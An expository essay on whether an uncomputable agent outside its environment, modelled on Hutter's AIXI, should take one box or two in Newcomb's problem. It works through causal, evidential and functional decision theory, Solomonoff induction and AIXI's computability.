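# Should an all-powerful agent outside its environment take one box or two in Newcomb's problem?

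## Newcomb's problem and an agent that stands outside its environment

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. A player can take one box or two, and the contents of one box depend on a prediction of what the player will do. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about which choice is right, but nearly all of the argument concerns humans or other physical players, whose brains or machinery a good enough predictor could examine. This section considers a player outside the world that contains the boxes. An ordinary computer could simulate that world, but the player can compute things that no computer can, and no predictor can access its reasoning. One view is that this player should take both boxes, because nothing connects its choice with what is already in the box. Judging that view requires a fairly exact account of the puzzle, the kinds of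 connection that might matter to a choice, and what the player could be.

### The boxes and two arguments about them

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the puzzle, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a *Scientific American* column, includes Nozick's response to more than 650 pages of readers' letters.

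A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the player's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows all of this. To stop the player from evading prediction by randomizing, Nozick adds that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the player to choose by some random event, such as a coin toss.

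| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

By the time the player chooses, the predictor has either placed the million or not. In both columns of the table, a player who takes both boxes gets exactly $1,000 more than one who takes a single box. In decision theory, an option *dominates* another if it does better in every state of the world. According to the *dominance argument*, a rational player takes the dominant option, which here is to take both boxes.

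The *expected-value argument* weighs each outcome by its probability given the choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. A player who takes only the opaque box has a 99% chance of the million, worth $990,000 on average. A player who takes both has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, which comes to $11,000. For a predictor that is right with probability *p* about either sort of player, one-boxing has the higher average whenever

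$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 \; > \; p \times 1{,}000 + (1-p) \times 1{,}001{,}000,$$

that is, whenever *p* is above 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss would do. Many of the letter-writers did this sum and saw no puzzle left. (The sum takes the value of money to be proportional to the amount. Nozick points out that the cutoff would otherwise move.)

People disagree about which argument to trust. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox for Gardner, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both; the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. Professional philosophers lean the other way. Among those who answered the question in the most recent PhilPapers survey, 39.03% favoured two boxes, 31.19% favoured one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). *Philosophers on Philosophy*, by the survey's organisers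 Bourget and Chalmers (2023), reports that 1,785 philosophers completed the survey in October and November 2020, but only 1,071 answered this question. The others skipped it or said they did not know the issue well enough.

A common complaint in the letters was that the dominance argument defeats itself. The predictor will have foreseen that anyone convinced by it would take both boxes, so that person will get only $1,000. Nozick thought this objection was too hasty, because two-boxers expect to get only $1,000 and still think that taking both boxes is right.

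Other readers objected that dominance reasoning is legitimate only if the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that here they aren't, since a full box is much more likely given one-boxing. Nozick had formulated this position in the original essay and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that one of two people was his father. One of them carried a dominant gene for a disease that kills in the mid-thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward scholarship. The man would mildly prefer an academic career to playing baseball, but he reasons that becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was but does not affect who his father was. On this account, whether dominance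 applies depends on whether the act influences the state.

The example shows that probabilistic dependence alone is not enough to set dominance aside. It is harder to say whether Newcomb's problem is the same kind of case. Nozick cautioned that whatever makes Newcomb's problem difficult and the example clear may also be a reason to decide them differently.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

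Philosophers have since turned the two arguments into general rules. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, given that the act is performed. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) presents both rules in one notation, which makes it easy to see where they differ.

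Let *a* be the act, *e* the percept that follows (here, the money the player finds), and *u*(*e*) its utility. Let *s* be a hidden state, which the agent cannot observe when it chooses but which may affect the result. In Newcomb's problem, *s* is the contents of the opaque box. Everitt and colleagues draw three arrows between these variables. Arrows run from *s* and *a* to *e* because the winnings depend on both the contents and the act. The third arrow runs from *s* to *a*. Although the sealed box does not influence the player's choice, its contents are correlated with that choice because the predictor filled the box according to what it knew about the player, and the arrow represents this correlation.

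Both rules tell the agent to maximise the average of *u*(*e*), but they take that average with different probabilities:

$$\text{EDT:} \quad P(e \mid a) = \sum_{s} P(e \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid a)$$

$$\text{CDT:} \quad P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_{s} P(e \mid s, a)\, P(s)$$

The notation do(*a*) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means imagining that the act is set from outside the diagram, which removes the arrow running into it. The act then gives no information about *s*. The two formulas are otherwise identical, so the dispute is only about whether to use P(*s* | *a*), the probability of the hidden state given the act, or P(*s*).

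With the 99% predictor, an EDT agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to the opaque box being full if it takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. That reproduces the figures of $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent takes one box. A CDT agent assigns the same probability *q* to the box being full whatever it does. One-boxing is then worth *q* times $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *q*, so the agent takes both.

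Everitt and colleagues include the *toxoplasmosis problem* to correct the impression that EDT is simply the better rule. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. Someone hands the agent a kitten, which it would enjoy petting. An EDT agent declines because petting the kitten is evidence of infection. Petting doesn't cause infection, though, so a CDT agent pets it. The problem has the same structure as Nozick's case of the reluctant baseball player, and most people side with CDT here.

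In both problems, the act does not cause the state *s*, but P(*s* | *a*) still differs from P(*s*). Everitt and colleagues describe the predictor's skill as creating an "information link" between the act and the hidden state. Without this link, P(*s* | *a*) equals P(*s*) for every available act, and the two formulas are identical. The case for two-boxing by a player outside the world rests on the claim that the player has neither a causal nor an informational link to the box.

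### What no computer can compute

Some of Gardner's readers thought the predictor impossible, mostly on grounds of physics or free will. In a remark that bears directly on the stranger player, Nozick replied that even if fixed laws determine everything a chooser does, the chooser need not be predictable, since events could follow "scientific laws that are not recursive". Logicians use *recursive* to mean computable, a term with an exact definition.

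A *Turing machine* is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite list of instructions, an endless tape for writing symbols, and unlimited time. Any program in an ordinary programming language can be carried out by some Turing machine, and a function is *computable* if some Turing machine computes it. A *computable environment* is a world whose behaviour can be reproduced by a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns what the agent sees. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources, then the class of computable environments contains every physically realisable environment, including ones with living intelligences in them. They call that assumption widely accepted, though not entirely undisputed. A predictor inside a computable environment is part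 of the program, so its forecasts are computable too.

Turing also proved that there are well-defined questions no program can answer. The best known is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, which is called the *halting problem*. Suppose some program H always answered this question correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop with its own text as input. D loops forever if H's answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if H's answer is that it does not stop. So H gives a wrong answer about D, and no such H can exist.

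*Hypercomputation* is the computing of functions beyond this limit. The usual model is a Turing machine with an *oracle*, an imaginary attachment that gives the right answer to any halting question in a single step. The oracle is stipulated, so nobody has to explain how it works. Turing's argument still applies to machines with this oracle, so none of them can determine which of them will halt. A stronger oracle can, but machines with that oracle have the same limitation, and so on without end. Logicians call this series of levels the *arithmetical hierarchy*.

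An ordinary computer can approach some uncomputable functions by making guesses that settle on the right answer at some unknown time. These functions are called *limit computable*. For the halting problem, a computer can run the program in question and display "does not stop" until the program stops, then change the display to "stops". The display is eventually right and stays right, but someone who sees "does not stop" never knows whether it is final.

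### Solomonoff induction

An agent with such powers still needs a way to learn about a world it does not know. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction, now called *Solomonoff induction*: keep every computable hypothesis that fits the data so far, and give the shorter ones more weight. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, write the weight that a string of data *x* receives as

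$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here *U* is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. The length of a program in bits is |*p*|, and each program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length, so a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program for about a millionth. If each bit of a program were chosen by a coin toss, the chance of getting one particular *n*-bit program would be 2 to the minus *n*. *M*(*x*) is therefore the chance that the machine, running on coin tosses, prints output that begins with *x*. To predict the next symbol, one compares the value of *M* for *x* followed by that symbol with *M*(*x*).

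The method learns quickly. If the data come from a computable source, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities have a finite expected total, even over an infinite future. By Solomonoff's theorem, this total is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the source. The predictor need not know the source in advance, as long as the source is on the list of all programs.

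### AIXI, one term at a time

Solomonoff's method makes predictions but does not choose actions. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added a rule for choosing them and named the resulting agent AIXI. It is the standard formal model of an agent that is as clever as possible and stands outside its environment, and the closest thing in the literature to an exact description of the all-powerful player in this problem.

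AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent sends an action *a*, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. This goes on until a final cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the agent's rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

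It is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum is Solomonoff's, adapted to an environment that responds to the agent's actions. Each *q* is an *environment program*, which takes the agent's whole sequence of actions as input and prints a sequence of observations and rewards. For each possible future, the sum includes every program that would produce both the actual history and that future, weighted by 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length. AIXI learns only by permanently excluding programs that get a past observation or reward wrong.

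The square bracket is what the agent wants, namely the total reward from now until the end.

The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent's planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the agent's best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose its next action. A chess program searches a tree of moves in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent's best reply, whereas AIXI averages over what the world may do. The "arg max" means that the formula returns the best action rather than its value.

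Suppose one cycle remains and the agent can pull a left or a right lever. Only two programs fit the history. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right. The second is 12 bits long and reverses those rewards. Pulling left scores 1/1,024 and pulling right scores 1/4,096, so AIXI pulls left. The real sum covers infinitely many programs but works the same way.

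Such an agent is "all-powerful" only in its thinking. AIXI can affect the world only by sending actions, so it can't put a million dollars into a sealed box. It isn't omniscient either. Genewein and colleagues explain that it is optimal on average, in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward across all computable environments under this weighting, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

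One detail of the formalism that matters for Newcomb's problem is how it treats time. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) includes in its definition of an environment a *chronological condition*, that an action has no effect on earlier percepts. In Leike and Hutter's version, if two sequences of actions agree up to cycle *t*, the environment must give the same probabilities to the percepts up to cycle *t*, however the actions differ afterwards. The condition applies only to percepts, so it does not cover the contents of a closed box until someone opens it.

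The other detail is that an environment program takes actions as *inputs*. It gives probabilities for percepts given the actions, but none for the actions themselves. Leike and Hutter stress that such an environment is therefore not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. So AIXI has nothing like the factor P(*a* | *s*) in the diagram that Everitt and colleagues use, and it never calculates how likely it was to act as it did.

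### An uncomputable agent in a world of computable hypotheses

No ordinary computer could run AIXI, although one could run every environment program that AIXI considers. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that this is because nobody can determine in general whether the universal machine will halt on a given input. To weigh its hypotheses exactly, AIXI has to know which programs reproduce the history. Some programs print the first half of it and then compute without printing anything. Such a program may print the rest after a trillion steps, or never. Telling which is again the halting problem, so no program can sort all the hypotheses.

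Hutter's 2012 article calls AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a computer could at least home in on its actions, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) corrects this. One obstacle is ties. When two actions look almost equally good, a computer can keep refining its estimate of each. If the gap keeps shrinking, the actions may be exactly equal or one may be slightly better, and no finite amount of refining will show which. It makes no difference which action the agent takes in a tie, but it is hard to find out whether there is one.

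They show that Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. So is a version of AIXI that chooses an action within a small margin of the best, and an ordinary halting oracle would be enough to run it. A stronger oracle, one that answers halting questions about machines that already have a halting oracle, would be enough to run exact AIXI. This fits a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a writer on AI alignment, that AIXI would need a "high-level" halting oracle.

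The exact agent may not need that much, despite the headline claim that AIXI "is not limit computable". The 2015 paper lists a bound strong enough to prove the claim only for an AIXI with an endless, discounted future and Hutter's original definition of long-run value. Under the definition that Leike and Hutter prefer, the listed bound shows only that AIXI is uncomputable. The difference hardly matters when one option is clearly better, because the exact agent and a sufficiently accurate near-optimal one pick the same option. Under either definition, no ordinary program computes what AIXI will do in every situation.

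An agent that knows which computable environment it is in can get arbitrarily close to the best policy without an oracle. Programmers have built working approximations of AIXI, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. These approximations are ordinary programs, so a predictor with a copy could run them.

### Outside and inside the world

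AIXI is a *non-embedded* agent, meaning that it is not part of its environment and interacts with it only by sending actions and receiving percepts. People and real machines are *embedded* agents. They are physical parts of the world they act on, so other parts of that world can inspect, copy or simulate them. A separate line of research studies how such agents should reason about a world that contains them. Genewein and colleagues observe that AIXI cannot consider the possibility that it is embedded, because all of its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI.

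Everitt and colleagues write that a non-embedded agent influences the environment only through its actions, and that "the environment has no other information about the agent". Read literally, this is a difficulty for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor can base its prediction only on the agent's past actions. AIXI's uncomputability alone doesn't limit the predictor this much. AIXI's defining equation fits on one line, and a predictor that can't run the agent might still reason about it. That the agent is inaccessible to the predictor therefore has to be a further assumption.

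The standard theory of choice for a non-embedded agent, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, starts from a function that assigns to each act *a* a probability distribution P*ₐ* over percepts. The right function is usually clear in chess or Go, but not in Newcomb's problem, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that Savage's theory cannot properly express the problem until someone supplies the function. The agent takes both boxes if the function is P(*e* | do(*a*)) and one box if it is P(*e* | *a*). AIXI gets its function from a weighted mixture of environment programs, so whether it takes one box or two depends on how those programs use the action they receive.

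## The case for taking both boxes

Most players have to decide whether to use P(*e* | do(*a*)) or P(*e* | *a*). According to the case for two-boxing, an agent outside the world can skip this question because the two functions are the same for it. Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction from the literature on Newcomb's problem and formal work on agents like AIXI.

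1. The environment is computable, and the predictor is part of it.
2. The agent's computation takes place outside the environment, and no program inside the environment could carry it out.
3. No predictor can access the agent's computation.
4. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses, and nobody changes the contents afterwards.
5. So the agent's choice does not cause the contents.
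6. The agent's choice also carries no information about the contents.
7. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking one.
8. So the agent should take both boxes.

The agent must also know that all of this is true and care only about the money from this one game. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out similar conditions for human players, who must not be trying to influence a later prediction or another player's winnings.

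### Why the choice does not cause the contents

The timing in premise 4 holds in every version of Newcomb's problem. In Neal's version, the player gets ample time to think in a separate room after the predictor has filled the boxes. Nothing the player thinks in that room can influence the prediction, though earlier thinking might have. Similarly, the agent outside the world may have affected the predictor through its earlier actions, but the action it is about to send will arrive too late to change the prediction.

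The causal claim has a loophole. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, as functionalists hold, then someone deliberating can't tell whether they are the real player or the simulation. The simulation chooses before the box is filled, and its choice causes what goes in. Neal concludes that even CDT recommends one box in this scenario. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) also explains one-boxing this way. So players can be sure the contents are already settled only if they are sure they are not the simulation.

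The first two premises close this loophole. A predictor inside a computable environment can run only ordinary programs, and the agent isn't one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents like AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than their environment, and notes that models of this kind require the agent to be larger than the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make the comparison more exact: AIXI sits at a harder level of incomputability than the environments among its hypotheses. An agent that knows it is solving the halting problem therefore knows that it isn't a program inside the predictor. (A program could falsely believe that it solves the halting problem, so the agent really does have to know what it is.)

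That is enough for a CDT agent to take both boxes. But a CDT agent with a human brain would usually take both too, so the agent's position outside its environment can affect the old dispute only through the claim about information.

### What the missing information link adds

An act is evidence about a hidden state if the act is more likely in some states than in others. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

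$$P(s \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(a)}$$

If P(*a* | *s*) is the same for every state *s*, it equals P(*a*), so the two cancel in Bayes' rule and P(*s* | *a*) is just P(*s*). Everitt and colleagues give the evidential side's reply to CDT, which is that an action that is not equally likely under all hidden states should change the agent's beliefs about those states, whether or not they are causally connected to the action. The same reasoning implies that an action that is equally likely under all hidden states should leave those beliefs unchanged.

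Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the opaque box is full, and that its own choice has no bearing on this. Taking one box is worth

$$0.3 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.7 \times 0 = 300{,}000$$

dollars on average, and taking both is worth

$$0.3 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.7 \times 1{,}000 = 301{,}000.$$

These figures are the same under CDT and EDT, because P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes) are both 0.3. Replacing 0.3 with any other probability would leave the same $1,000 gap.

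It helps to compare this with an ordinary Newcomb predictor who is right 99% of the time. An agent facing that predictor could also think that the box has a 30% chance of being full. It would just have to think, before deciding, that it had about a 29.6% chance of taking one box, since 0.296 × 0.99 + 0.704 × 0.01 is roughly 0.3. The expected winnings would then be:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
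| 99% predictor, CDT | $300,000 | $301,000 |
| 99% predictor, EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| No information link, CDT | $300,000 | $301,000 |
| No information link, EDT | $300,000 | $301,000 |

Removing the information link doesn't change the CDT rows at all. Its whole effect is on EDT.

It also removes a well-known complaint about two-boxing, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises as "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" EDT agents almost always leave Newcomb's problem as millionaires, and CDT agents almost never do. But if a thousand agents with no link to the box took one box and a thousand more took both, about 300 in each group would find the million. The two-boxers would leave with $1,000 more each, on average, so the complaint would count against the one-boxers.

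MacDermott and colleagues' diagram of the problem includes the agent's decision rule as well as its act, and the predictor's forecast depends on that rule. The act is evidence about the rule behind it, and so about the forecast and the money. A CDT agent imagines setting the act from outside, which cuts the link between rule and act. An EDT agent keeps that link and reasons along the whole path. If the predictor has no information about the agent, the link between the agent's rule and the forecast is missing instead. The act may still teach the agent something about its own rule, but not about the forecast.

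The same change affects functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that output has an effect. In MacDermott and colleagues' diagram, the agent imagines changing its decision rule. Changing the rule normally affects the winnings through both the act and the prediction. Without the link to the prediction, it affects them only through the act, so an FDT agent would take both boxes too.

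### Savage's theory

Since the two functions now agree, the agent can use Savage's theory without first having to choose between them. It takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{e} P_a(e)\,u(e),$$

where P*ₐ* is the single function on which CDT and EDT now agree. In a known environment, that is a straightforward calculation of expected utility. The agent with the 30% box does the sums above and takes both boxes, without any theory about what its own choice would reveal.

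Everitt and colleagues find no proper way to state the ordinary Newcomb's problem in this framework, because the hidden state and the act are not independent in that problem. Their full model of a single decision multiplies three probabilities: the probability that the box is full, the probability of the winnings given the contents and the act, and P(*a* | *s*), the probability of the act given the contents. In Newcomb's problem, the third reflects the predictor's accuracy. Savage's P*ₐ* does not represent it separately, so someone has to decide beforehand whether to ignore it, as CDT does, or use it to revise the probability of a full box, as EDT does.

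When the act is equally likely whatever the box contains, the agent gets the same answer whether it uses P(*a* | *s*) or ignores it. The agent has a single P*ₐ*, and Savage's theory applies.

A world can contain information about an agent outside it, such as AIXI's one-line equation. So we can't conclude from the agent being outside its environment that Savage's theory applies and that there is therefore no information link.

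### Three readings of "no predictor can access its computation"

Premise 3 is therefore the one that has to support the claim about information, and it can mean several things.

On the *weak* reading, the predictor cannot run the agent's computation. This is the easiest reading to defend because it follows from the first two premises. But it still allows a predictor that knows how the agent works and reasons about what it will do. For example, if someone asks a hypercomputer whether a program that prints "1" and then stops will ever stop, anyone can predict without a hypercomputer that it will answer yes. If the choice between one box and two is predictable in a similar way, then the box's contents may well depend on what sort of agent is choosing, and it doesn't follow that the choice carries no information about them.

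On the *middle* reading, the predictor can neither run the agent nor reason from its specification, perhaps because nobody in the environment has ever seen the equation. It could still use statistics. Neal's realistic predictors look at facts about human players, such as age, birthplace and grades, and use whatever patterns connect these facts with one-boxing. They are far from perfect, but good enough for EDT to recommend one box. The agent outside the world has no birthplace, but it may have a history of actions. Suppose it has played a hundred unrelated games, and players with similar records have usually gone on to take both boxes. A predictor that knows this has some evidence about the agent's choice without any access to its computation.

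Neal would still take both boxes against a statistical predictor, but the argument for doing so is causal and applies equally to a human player. The agent's hypercomputation and its place outside the world don't strengthen that argument.

Only the *strong* reading excludes every such clue, leaving the predictor with no information that correlates with the agent's choice. A predictor meeting the agent for the first time, with no specification or record of it, might fill the box if a random number between 1 and 100 is 30 or below. Or it might leave the box empty for every stranger. This second predictor will be right whenever a stranger takes both boxes, but it would have made the same forecast if the stranger had taken one.

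On this reading the argument is valid without further assumptions, but premise 3 becomes more or less the claim that the choice carries no information about the contents. Someone who doubts that claim will doubt the premise for the same reasons. Pointing to the agent's enormous computing power won't help, since the weak reading already includes all of it.

Neal distinguishes the accuracy that an outside observer would measure from the accuracy that the player believes in, and EDT uses the player's beliefs. If the agent wrongly thought that the predictor's record with humans extended to itself, EDT would favor taking one box, no matter how inaccessible the agent was to the predictor. Even a small error could matter, because with these prizes EDT switches to one box as soon as the agent thinks a full box is more than a tenth of a percentage point likelier if it takes one box than if it takes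 two. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) likewise makes the verdict depend on how much the player expects the predictor's extra data to reduce its uncertainty about the choice.

### Getting from the weak reading to the strong one

A further assumption might close the gap. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* suggests that predicting whether someone will one-box is "you-complete", meaning that a reliable predictor must have a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person. If that is true of the agent outside the world, and no predictor can run a copy of it, then no predictor can reliably forecast the agent's choice.

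This only partly works, because a predictor can fall well short of "reliably" predicting the agent and still be informative enough for EDT to favour one box. Neal accepts something close to the assumption, holding that nearly perfect prediction requires simulation, but also holds that ordinary statistical patterns are enough for the modest accuracy at which EDT and CDT disagree. The halting example is also a problem for the assumption, since it shows that some of a very powerful agent's answers are easy to predict without a copy of the agent.

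The agent's power might also let it find out what the predictor did. The environment is computable, so an agent that knew the right environment program and its starting state could run it and learn whether the box is full. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. EDT agrees with CDT there, because a player who can already see the contents learns nothing more about them from choosing. An agent that had calculated the contents would be in much the same position.

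This route does not depend on the predictor's ignorance, but it requires the agent to know a lot. AIXI's percepts may be consistent with some environment programs in which the opaque box is full and others in which it is empty. Knowing the contents also doesn't improve them. If the predictor has correctly foreseen that the agent will calculate the contents and take both boxes, the agent will calculate that the opaque box is empty.

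### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

One objection to the strong reading is that it removes the predictor's skill, and with it the puzzle. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. In the two-boxer's game, the player sets the probability of each choice independently of the prediction, and the predictor sets only the probability of each forecast, so the forecast can't depend on the choice. Two-boxing then has the highest expected payoff whatever the predictor does. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor sets how the forecast depends on the choice, and one-boxing is best if the forecast is accurate enough. Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once.

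The 30% box illustrates the conflict. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing 30% of the time regardless of what the agent does, it is right about 30% of one-boxing choices and 70% of two-boxing choices. Without an information link, these two rates always add up to 100%, but for the 99% predictor they add up to 198%.

A player certain to take one box, or certain to take both, is an apparent exception. Its choice is trivially independent of the forecast, even when the predictor is perfect, because the choice never varies. But Wolpert and Benford point out that a player limited to these two strategies does better by being certain to take one box, so this sort of independence can't support two-boxing. This matters for AIXI because it follows a fixed rule, and someone who knew what it would do could call its choice independent of anything. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the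 agent's model to give every available action a nonzero probability while the agent deliberates. The argument for two-boxing needs independence that holds across both options in that model.

Neal rejects the two-boxer's game as a reading of Newcomb's problem because it discards the defining feature, a predictor with some skill at predicting the players' choices. This is a fair objection to Wolpert and Benford, who are interpreting the standard puzzle, but it has less force when the agent really is inaccessible in the strong sense. The predictor may have been right about 99% of human players and still have no skill at predicting this agent. An agent that knows this has no reason to treat the human record as evidence about its own box. Neal thinks two-boxing is right even when the predictor has this skill, because a choice can be correlated with a prediction without causing it.

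## The case for one box: what else depends on the agent's decision

One-boxers argue that the link between a choice and its prediction differs from other correlations because a good predictor's forecast depends on the outcome of the player's reasoning, whereas a gene or a parasite does not. A player who ignores this difference will predictably leave with $1,000.

### A decision as the output of a function

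In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) turned this idea into a rule by adding computations to the causal diagrams that CDT uses. If several things in the world carry out the same computation, one node stands for its result, and the agent decides as if it were setting that node. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents a later version, FDT, which describes an agent as an implementation of a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. An FDT agent asks which output of this function would have the best results, whereas a CDT agent asks which act would.

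Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees the first display can be fairly sure of the second. Yudkowsky and Soares say both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators are pink, that is only a coincidence, because swapping one for a green model would leave the other pink. A predictor with an accurate model of the player is like the second calculator, though it may work quite differently inside. Its errors weaken the dependence without removing it.

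In Newcomb's problem, let *F* stand for the output of the agent's own decision function, and *V* for its winnings. An FDT agent takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\big[V \mid \mathrm{do}(F = a)\big].$$

Setting *F* changes both the act and the forecast. With the 99% predictor, this gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. FDT and EDT differ in cases like the toxoplasmosis problem. In a similar case, where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, an FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not depend on its decision function's output.

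Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the dominance argument. They say that holding the forecast fixed while changing the act is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. If we hold the predictor's accuracy fixed instead, switching from one box to two makes the player worse off. They conclude that each decision theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test between them.

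The theory has a serious gap. What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent comparing its options has to suppose at least one mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, but they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians who suppose a falsehood accept whatever follows from it, and that everything follows from it, including that the box contains a round square. He would rather have the agent suppose that it is *the kind of agent* who takes one box, which is at least possible.

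This gap could be wider for an all-powerful agent, because it can't share the mathematicians' ignorance about any question its oracle answers. But it may still be ignorant about itself, since Turing's argument also applies to machines with oracles.

### AIXI and its own equation

AIXI's choice is also the output of a known function, and anyone in the environment who has AIXI's one-line equation can reason about that function. Some one-boxers use this to explain why AIXI would lose.

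Suppose AIXI has ample evidence that the predictor filled the box or left it empty before AIXI had to choose. On this account, AIXI then gives most of the weight to environment programs in which the contents are already settled. It feeds each action into each program, and in each of these programs taking both boxes returns $1,000 more. The predictor can follow that reasoning without evaluating an uncomputable formula, so it leaves the box empty. AIXI can follow the predictor's reasoning in turn, so it correctly expects an empty box, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000.

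If the equation had returned "one box", the same predictor would have put the million in the box. AIXI never considers this possibility, because it evaluates actions as inputs to programs, and none of those programs contains a variable for the value of the equation itself. On this diagnosis, AIXI may be right about everything in the environment, including that the box is empty, but it mistakenly fails to identify with the equation that the predictor is thinking about.

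The diagnosis concerns AIXI's design more than its powers. Yudkowsky and Soares build self-reference into FDT with Kleene's second recursion theorem, which shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. The theorem also holds for machines with an oracle, so a hypercomputing agent could in principle have a model of the world that includes a variable for its own output. It would take one box if it thought the predictor's forecast varied with that output.

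A computable predictor can't compute all of an uncomputable function. But an accurate representation is enough for Yudkowsky and Soares, and in this game the predictor needs to get only one value right. Their argument therefore holds under weak inaccessibility as long as some predictor can work out that value by reasoning. It does not apply if the predictor has neither the equation nor anything else that would vary with the agent's decision.

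### When the agent already knows what is in the box

An agent that can run the environment program might learn what is in the boxes before choosing. In that case, EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes, but FDT recommends taking only one.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes when it sees that the million is missing. With a 99% predictor, the function's two possible outputs for "I see a million" are worth

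$$\text{one box:}\quad 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times q \times 1{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes:}\quad 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times q \times 1{,}000$$

If *q* is 1, that comes to $990,010 against $11,000. An FDT agent that sees a million dollars therefore leaves the $1,000 in the other box. It reasons that if its function returned "both boxes" here, it would probably be seeing an empty box.

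So the agent can't settle the dispute by calculating the contents. An EDT agent even has a reason not to calculate them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would pay for a blindfold in the transparent version, because it knows that an agent who can see the million will take both boxes and that the predictor will have foreseen this. An all-powerful EDT agent might likewise pay to avoid simulating the predictor.

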